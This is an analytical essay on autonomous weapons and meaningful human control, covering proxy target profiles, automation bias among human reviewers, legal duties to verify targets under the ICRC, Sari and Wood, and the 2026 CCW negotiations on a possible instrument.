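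Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's *Army of None*. A girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. She was arguably a lawful target, but the team did not shoot her, and the soldiers needed no rule about children to make that decision. A weapon that attacked everyone it could lawfully attack might have killed her. A designer could now add an exception for children, but only because someone has thought of the case.

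People can also switch to other evidence when a sign becomes unreliable. If soldiers hear that the enemy has stolen their army's uniforms, they stop trusting uniforms and look for something else. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own image classifier, a human operator and separate surveillance reports. If it loses communications and has only the classifier left, it may have to withdraw. Withdrawing is a useful response to missing evidence, but it doesn't involve finding a substitute.

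A machine with several cues could go further by comparing them. Suppose two independent cues are each right 95% of the time. They agree in 90.5% of cases, because both are right in 90.25% and both wrong in 0.25%. If one cue's accuracy falls to 70%, they agree in only 68%. The machine could detect this drop, but it couldn't tell which cue had failed, because agreement would fall to 68% either way. A third independent cue that was still right 95% of the time would let it identify the bad one, because the two good cues would still agree 90.5% of the time, while the bad one would agree with each of them only 68% of the time. The machine could then stop using the bad cue without being instructed to.

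Relying on several cues doesn't work if they fail together, or if they all still indicate the same thing but that thing no longer matters. When an army gives its trucks to a relief agency, the trucks' shape, heat and sound still match one another. A soldier who heard about the gift would know that all three had become useless as signs of a lawful target.

He would know this because he understands what the sign indicates. He knows that a military truck is a target because the enemy uses it, so news about who uses it now is relevant even though the truck looks the same. This understanding also explains how people recognise defeaters that nobody has listed. A classifier trained to output "military truck" has learned to connect pictures with a label, but it has no information about why the label matters.

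Devitt uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal knowledge" and "reflective knowledge". An archer who hits the target through skill rather than a lucky gust has something like animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge adds an understanding of how one came to the belief and how it fits with everything else one knows. A weapon that reliably recognises trucks could have animal knowledge. Devitt thinks reflective knowledge should govern decisions to kill, and that a future weapon might achieve it through layers of probabilistic models in which general principles constrain particular judgements. She also associates fast, instinctive decisions with animal knowledge, so a soldier who fires at a uniform during an ambush may be using only animal knowledge.

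People dispute whether a machine could really *know* what a sign means, but tracking doesn't depend on the answer. Testers can look for any difference that understanding would make to a machine's behaviour, such as stopping an attack when news arrives about the trucks. Understanding that made no difference to any behaviour, real or possible, would matter only to the right-reasons argument. A machine with many cues and explicit exceptions could therefore be somewhat open to defeaters and somewhat able to switch evidence. Its range would be narrower than an attentive soldier's, and the gap would be largest in situations its designers had not foreseen.

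### Whose reasons?

The phrase "the relevant moral reasons of humans" is ambiguous, so it is unclear what even a perfectly sensitive weapon would have to be sensitive to. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain. Her belief and her wish to stay dry are her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella.

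Suppose a commander sends a weapon against a convoy because he believes it is carrying ammunition, when it is actually carrying food to a refugee camp. A weapon that tracked his motivating reason would attack, but one that tracked the normative reasons would not. If the published accounts are right, the missiles that hit the school in Minab went where planners had sent them, so they followed their users' intentions but failed to respond to the facts.

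Many writers on meaningful human control describe the reasons a system must track as mental states. Umbrello, for example, includes objectives, programs and strategies. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's deny that drug addicts control their actions. Addicts act on motivating reasons, namely their cravings, but they cannot respond to the facts that favour stopping. If such theories justify the tracking condition, it must concern normative reasons as well.

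Veluwenkamp's interpretation conflicts with one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples. A commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the tracking condition is satisfied because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. On Veluwenkamp's interpretation, it isn't satisfied, because the facts don't favour the attack. But then the commander lacks meaningful human control, and she seems to escape responsibility for a deliberate crime.

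Another of Veluwenkamp's arguments suggests a solution. Some reasons are agent-relative, such as a son's reason to visit a woman because she is *his* mother. Others are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply to everyone, and many consequentialists think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If the fact that a convoy carries food is a reason for everyone not to attack it, then it is a reason for the designer, the commander and the minister, so the weapon's failure to respond to it doesn't show which of them was in control.

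Veluwenkamp sees three options. Supporters of the tracking condition could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to one side of a major dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons and find some other justification for the condition. Or they could stop using tracking to decide who is responsible and use the tracing condition instead, which depends on who understood the system and their own role in it. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option. It also explains why the criminal commander is responsible even though her weapon fails to track the right reasons, since the attack still traces back to her.

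### The device and the system around it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to a system that includes people, interfaces and surroundings as well as a machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if engineers give it a separate lane. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, cites George Lucas's view that moral and lawful conduct depends on the whole system, not only on the machines in it.

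This changes the verdict on the mine. Suppose 40 soldiers use one path and 60 villagers use another, and an officer mines only the soldiers' path. The officer and the mines together endanger all of the soldiers and none of the villagers, a difference of 100 percentage points on the earlier measure. Together they can distinguish soldiers from villagers, which a mine's spring cannot do alone, because the officer knows who uses each path.

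But his contribution ends when he walks away. If a villager takes the other path next week, or a soldier comes along it to surrender, only the spring can respond. Counting people as part of the system helps only if they can learn about a change and act on it in time. For the munition in the valley, different parts of the system would have to respond to different facts.

| Change after launch | Who or what could register it | What would stop the attack |
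|---|---|---|
| The radar stops emitting | The munition | The munition breaks off |
| Headquarters cancels the flight | Staff | A recall, if the munition accepts one |
| Friendly troops capture the radar | The troops | A report to the staff and then a recall |
| The crew parks beside a clinic | Possibly no one | Nothing, unless someone sees it and can recall the munition |

Like the man with agoraphobia, an organisation can be receptive to a reason without being reactive to it. This can happen when one person recognises a relevant fact but others fail to act on it. At Minab, an analyst had reportedly recorded the changes to the site, but not in the target database, and the organisation did not act on them.

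In the case of the pilot in the rain, Umbrello locates control in the military as a whole and not in the pilot, because planners had checked the compound, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen the bomb. He concludes that "full" autonomy need not be a problem if good planning and design support the weapon. This argument works well for the compound, because people examined that particular target and the bomb goes to fixed coordinates. It doesn't apply to a weapon that searches for a type of target, since nobody has examined the one it will find. Umbrello concedes that planning may be insufficient for ground weapons in changing situations, and he relies on design to compensate. Whether the system tracks the reasons in those situations again depends on what the device can detect.

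The people who control such weapons have to track the facts too. Devitt holds that they need knowledge that is "safe, not lucky", valid in the context and open to scrutiny. She imagines a combatant in a tank who is about to fire at a building when a surveillance feed warns of civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are walking past. The combatant's belief is true and well grounded, because the feed has been reliable before. Yet she would have believed it even if the street had been empty, so on Nozick's theory she does not know it.

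A commander could be lucky in the same way. Suppose he launches the munition because he read in an old briefing that only the enemy operates such radars in the valley. The briefing was copied from one for another region, but it happens to be true of this one. Every strike is lawful, and the munition's behaviour varies with target status as it should. But the commander would still have launched if an ally had moved a radar of the same make into the valley.

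Devitt doesn't think people always need to know how a machine reaches its answers. Under reliabilism, a belief has value if a reliable process produced it, even when nobody can explain the process. That would let armies use some systems with obscure inner workings, provided they test them thoroughly. But the background classifier was also reliable where its developers tested it. An operator has to know at least where a classifier stops being reliable, and knowing which features it uses helps a great deal with that.

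Hand-written criteria make this easier but don't guarantee it. Devitt gives Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, as an example of a system that is reliable within narrow limits. Its criteria include whether an object is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. She considers Phalanx safe because only offensive weapons could meet these criteria. But the Tornado that the Patriot battery shot down over Kuwait had also met flight criteria meant for missiles. An operator therefore needs to know both what the criteria are supposed to pick out and what else in the sky that day could meet them.

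## Whether humans still control what is attacked and why

People choose the target profile of an autonomous weapon, decide where it will search, and launch it. One can still doubt that they control what it attacks, or that it attacks for their reasons. The doubt rests on four claims:

1. The commander orders attacks on a legal category, such as the enemy's military lorries.
2. The weapon attacks whatever matches its profile, which describes a different category, such as vehicles with a certain outline and green covers.
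3. The commander may not know which things belong to one category but not the other.
4. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output cannot detect the difference.

If all four are true, proxies leave humans with little control over what is attacked and why. The commander still decides that there will be attacks, but the features in the profile determine what the weapon hits, and nobody is well placed to notice when something has those features but there is no moral reason to attack it.

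Every target profile is defined differently from the legal category it stands for, but this does no harm where both cover the same people and objects. It matters more whether the commander knows how they differ. This is easier with crude weapons, since anyone who lays a mine knows that it responds to weight and can work out who else is heavy enough to set it off. The user of a trained classifier may have only an accuracy figure, and if the classifier relies on the background of its pictures, even the developers may not know that it does.

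An autonomous weapon has no reviewer who approves each strike, though a supervisor may be able to stop one. Decision-support systems depend on reviewers, and investigators examine strikes of both kinds afterwards. Suppose a classifier marks 113 lorries, of which 95 are lawful targets and 18 are civilian, and a reviewer's screen shows the label "military lorry" and a high score for each. The reviewer has no basis for rejecting one rather than another. Rejecting 18 at random would remove about three of the civilian lorries and 15 of the targets. To do better, the reviewer must have and use information that isn't in the output, such as the original image, data from another sensor, or an answer from someone who knows whose lorries they are.

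### Reviewers and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, ranks it first among the dangers of teaming people with military AI. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine incidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences, and warn that the bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also learned to trust their system.

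Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes an experiment resembling target review. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A supposed team member then offered a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described its testing and training as strong or weak, and whether its advice was correct. In a further condition, participants got no advice.

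*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses much the same task to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Each participant classifies ten aircraft by the taper of their wings and the shape of their wing tips and tail. After each answer, participants see the advice and then confirm or change their answer. They have relied on an AI too much if they drop a correct answer because it disagreed, and too little if they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice.

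Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on the advice. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course.

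In these experiments, the shape of the aircraft determines the right answer. In a war, both sides may fly the same model or use the same radar, and a reviewer who looks at the same features as the machine will then confirm its mistake, however careful he is. The experiments test whether people hold on to their own judgement under pressure from a machine, but not whether they can distinguish a target's status from the features used as a proxy for it.

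Experts may also resist automation bias better than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine civilian studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Several of the others used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. An intelligence analyst with time and a stake in the answer should do better, but the officers who described 20-second checks of Lavender's output worked more like the crowd workers.

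People can also err by relying on AI too little. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. But they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction.

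That policy would be dangerous if the target classifier's scores were wrong for the area. Suppose 12 of the 18 civilian lorries get high scores because they share a misleading feature with the targets, and the other six get low scores. A reviewer with access to the images catches 80% of errors when he checks carefully, but only 20% when a high score leads him to relax. He would catch about seven of the 18 errors, compared with about 14 if he checked every lorry carefully. The Air Force program had 90% confidence in answers that were mostly wrong, so such a reviewer would have given nearly all its errors the least scrutiny.

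### The four parts of target verification

The law's main safeguard against such errors is the duty to verify targets. Sari divides this duty into four parts, which armed forces normally spread over many people and several stages of planning.

| Part | What it involves | Who does it when a weapon uses a learned profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting evidence about the object and the situation around it | People before launch, then the weapon's sensors |
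| Assessing reliability | Judging how far to trust that evidence | People set the required score, and the weapon computes whether an object reaches it |
| Legal characterisation | Deciding whether the object is a military objective | People, for a whole category, before launch |
| Individuation | Confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the evidence and the legal decision concern | The weapon |

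A learned profile therefore does all of the individuation and part of the information gathering and reliability assessment. People formally keep the legal characterisation, but in practice they have decided only that military lorries are lawful targets. The learned features determine whether a pick-up with a canvas roof counts as a military lorry.

Sari treats comparing a reading with a threshold as an assessment of reliability, but it is a limited one, because a score of 0.9 does not show whether a bomber is real or a decoy painted on the tarmac. He cites a manual on air and missile warfare that calls for up-to-date and reliable sources and tells attackers to allow for enemy disinformation. Under Denmark's manual, several independent types of information are preferable.

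The law attaches great weight to the part that the machine takes over completely, which is selecting the particular person or object to attack. Sari shows that the legal duty concerns that particular person or object, and that classifying a type of object does not satisfy it. When an international tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about specific targets there and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, appeal judges refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful.

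That second ruling bears on weapons like the Harpy, whose users rely on what they know about the search area. The commander needs grounds for applying this knowledge to every radar that might match, and knowing that the area as a whole is hostile is not enough.

Sari concludes that people cannot complete the duty at launch because nobody knows the particular target then. The same applies to proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The weapon could send its data back for a person to weigh the harm against the advantage, but that takes time. It could make the assessment itself, but almost nobody thinks current systems can do this. Or it could break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, but that would rule out many lawful attacks.

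### Who may make the legal judgement

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful. Since no one intervenes after the weapon is activated, people have to make every legal assessment beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon.

Sari thinks this position is self-defeating. Part of verification concerns the specific object, and when the weapon is activated, there is no specific object to assess. If people must do all the legal work themselves, they cannot finish it, and no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would therefore drop the rule against delegation. Article 57 of the Protocol is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not specify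 what instruments they may use. He thinks a weapon that holds fire when its confidence is too low even applies the presumption of civilian status.

Sari holds that commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, so a person must do any part of the job that a person could do more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. But when human involvement would take too much time and the machine can verify well enough, he would let the machine carry out all four parts of the job.

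The ICRC has a possible way out of his dilemma. A commander doesn't have to see an object in order to judge it. Let M be the set of things that match the profile and L the set of lawful targets. Before launch, the commander can judge that

for every x in area A during time T: if x is in M, then x is in L

If a naval officer has good reason to think that anything flying at his ship at missile speed tonight is an enemy missile, he has already judged every such object, including those that nobody has fired yet. The machine then only has to detect whether a given object is flying at the ship at that speed, which is the sort of technical task the ICRC allows.

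This works only where the general judgement is justified, and it is hard to justify because the ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful. Suppose a weapon will make 40 strikes, each with an independent 95% chance of being lawful. The chance that all 40 are lawful is only 13%. To be 95% sure of all 40, the commander would need each strike to have about a 99.87% chance of being lawful.

Sari and the ICRC therefore disagree most about weapons that classify fairly well but are used where it isn't safe to generalise about the things that could match the target profile. Sari would ask whether 95% certainty is enough for the attack in question, while the ICRC would not allow the weapon there. Sari's reading of Article 57 seems better, because the text doesn't reserve each part of verification for people. But the ICRC's approach keeps more human control, because a commander who has judged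 everything that could match has a reason for each strike. If the commander knows only that the machine meets an accuracy standard, that is a reason to trust the machine, but the commander has no view about the particular lorry it hits.

### When a known proxy carries out a judgement

The hollowing-out argument fails when the commander's general judgement accounts for the difference between what the profile matches and what may lawfully be attacked. If he knows what the profile matches, has test results from similar conditions, and limits the weapon to a place and time where the matches are lawful targets, then the proxy is a means of carrying out his judgement.

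In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, December 2025), Nathan Wood, who leads a research group on military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that critics of autonomous weapons misread the principle of distinction. This rule requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and attack only the former. Wood says it regulates how people use weapons and doesn't require the weapons themselves to make the distinction, which a rifle or grenade can't do. In his view, commanders must therefore learn what an autonomous weapon does badly and choose its missions accordingly.

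Wood also thinks that machines need to recognise less than critics suppose. In a war between regular armies, telling a tank from a civilian vehicle is mostly object recognition. The law protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so a weapon only has to recognise acts such as dropping a rifle and raising one's hands. The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot strafing a trench usually can't see that an enemy is helpless, as an infantryman in the trench could, but that doesn't make strafing illegal.

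Wood disagrees with the ICRC most sharply over foreseeable false matches. Suppose an anti-tank weapon will probably destroy 20 tanks and one civilian excavator. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon where civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood thinks the attack may be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the civilian harm is not excessive.

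The ICRC and Wood count attacks differently. For the ICRC, each strike on a selected object is an attack, so the strike on the excavator is an attack on a civilian object. Wood holds that only people can attack and that the weapon executes a process, so there is one attack, aimed at the tanks, and the excavator is incidental damage. On Wood's view, a false match is one more harm for the commander to weigh, and the weapon does not have to meet any particular level of precision in advance.

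Wood tests his view on a harder case. An enemy command centre in a city holds many soldiers and usually five to ten civilians, and destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law permits and even requires using the drone, since it does less harm than the bomb.

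The comparison of deaths is hard to dismiss, but the example supports Wood less than it seems to. If an officer ordered soldiers to shoot anyone in the building who was holding something long, knowing that this included the cleaners, few would call the cleaners' deaths incidental. If, as Wood says, whatever the drone does traces back to the person who deployed it, that person has adopted much the same rule as the officer. The drone also recognises the soldiers by their combat dress, so its user could spare the cleaners by switching off the weapon detector. Wood relies on the duty to minimise civilian harm, which seems to require this.

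A soldier in a back room might also have time to raise his hands before the drone reached him, but Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier. The ICRC warns that using weapons against people on a large scale may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, if the weapons cannot recognise clear surrender or helplessness.

Wood's argument also assumes that the commander knows how many mistakes to expect and what causes them, which a user of a learned profile may not know. If the user does know, Wood is right that a weapon's limitations are a matter for the commander's judgement. But Wood also requires people to understand a system well enough to assess its risks, and this requirement counts against using the weapon without that knowledge.

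The political theorist Elke Schwarz objected on different grounds in 2021, arguing that working with AI weapons gradually takes away people's opportunity to act as moral agents and limits their capacity to do so. The system determines what operators see and how quickly they must respond, and it presents targets as items to process. An operator could then follow every rule about knowledge and testing and still have little chance to ask whether an attack should happen.

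Commanders can reply that they exercise moral agency earlier, when they choose the category of target, the area and the time. This is convincing for a ship's missile defence, because there is no moral reason to spare an incoming missile. It is less convincing when the targets are people. The snipers Scharre describes in Afghanistan decided about a particular girl after seeing her, which a commander who activates a weapon hours before it finds anyone cannot do. An artillery officer can't either, so Schwarz's objection isn't specific to autonomous weapons. But it is strongest when a machine selects individual people, since someone looking at them might have found a reason to hold fire.

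### What the proposed limits would do

Several proposed rules would strengthen the link between a proxy and target status, but each would still allow different errors. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The signatures of these objects are the best guides to their status. The rule would prohibit autonomous attacks on requisitioned lorries and hotels with troops in them. It would not by itself protect a radar that friendly forces have captured, or stop a weapon from attacking a decoy.

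A ban on weapons that target people would remove the cases in which proxies are weakest. But if Wood is right that some of these weapons would kill fewer civilians than bombs do, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC's proposed ban covers only weapons designed or used to attack people directly, so a weapon could still strike a troop carrier with 12 soldiers inside, some of whom might be wounded. The ban also would not cover decision-support systems that select people by their phone records.

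The ICRC would also prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using one to firing blind. Users would have to understand the sensors and the profile, how weather affects them, and how the weapon reacts to spoofing. This requirement addresses the claim that commanders may not know how the two categories differ. For a learned profile, a useful test is whether the user can list what else in the area might match it, since users can't be expected to follow every calculation in the network. Making that list requires testing the profile on non-targets and on changed backgrounds. But a profile can be well understood and still be a bad one, as with the anti-personnel mine.

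Limits on a weapon's search area and time make a general judgement about matches easier to justify. Suppose civilian vehicles that match a profile appear at random, at an average rate of one per 100 square kilometres per hour. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for two hours will encounter an average of 0.2 such vehicles, with an 18% chance of encountering at least one. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for a day will encounter an average of 24. A short search also leaves less time for a radar's crew to move next to a clinic, though they may already be there when it starts.

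If a weapon continues to learn after activation, it may not use the profile that was tested, however thorough the tests were. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and says that a change in how a weapon selects targets requires a new legal review. A ban on changes after activation would ensure that the commander's judgement and the test results apply to the profile the weapon uses. It would not prevent errors caused by changes in the world, such as an aid agency starting to use donated army lorries. It would also slow an army's response to new disguises.

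The ICRC also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them. This would help when the supervisor has information the weapon cannot sense, such as a report that friendly forces have captured the radar. It would help much less if the supervisor saw only the weapon's own label and score. The ICRC adds that an attacker can't excuse a failure to take precautions by saying the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon would allow a feasible check, the law may require the attacker to use it.

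### The negotiations of 2026

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group worked from a draft known as the rolling text. Under the version of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyses, states must follow humanitarian law when they use autonomous weapons, and responsibility cannot pass to machines. The draft requires human judgement and control, but not necessarily constant direct control. It also says the weapons' critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

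The explainability requirement is directly relevant to learned profiles, but the draft left unclear which tasks humans must do themselves. It called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks this could mean either that a human must be responsible for the assessment, however people and machines divide the work, or that humans must make the assessment themselves, as the ICRC maintains. The chair's commentary doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Several delegations had also complained that the group's standard of human judgement and control was too vague.

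The draft's definition could also affect how much a human reviewer has to do. It covers systems that "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Some delegations feared that a person who rubber-stamps the machine's proposals would take a system outside the definition, because the machine would no longer perform all three functions alone. A state could then avoid the rules by adding a reviewer with severe automation bias. Sari proposes defining selection broadly, as the whole process of finding and choosing a target, so that a token approval at the end would not take the system outside the definition.

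Before the convention's review conference in November, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide its legal nature. The conference then gave them a mandate to develop the instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. They are to recommend its legal form in 2028, which could be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026.

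Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open, A News reported. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. It pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules.

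Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has named the General Assembly as another place where negotiations could begin. States have gone further than the convention before. They restricted anti-personnel mines under it in 1980 and 1996, and most then banned them in a separate treaty in 1997. The ICRC credits that treaty with greatly reducing the number of victims, but adds that the mines have not disappeared, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.
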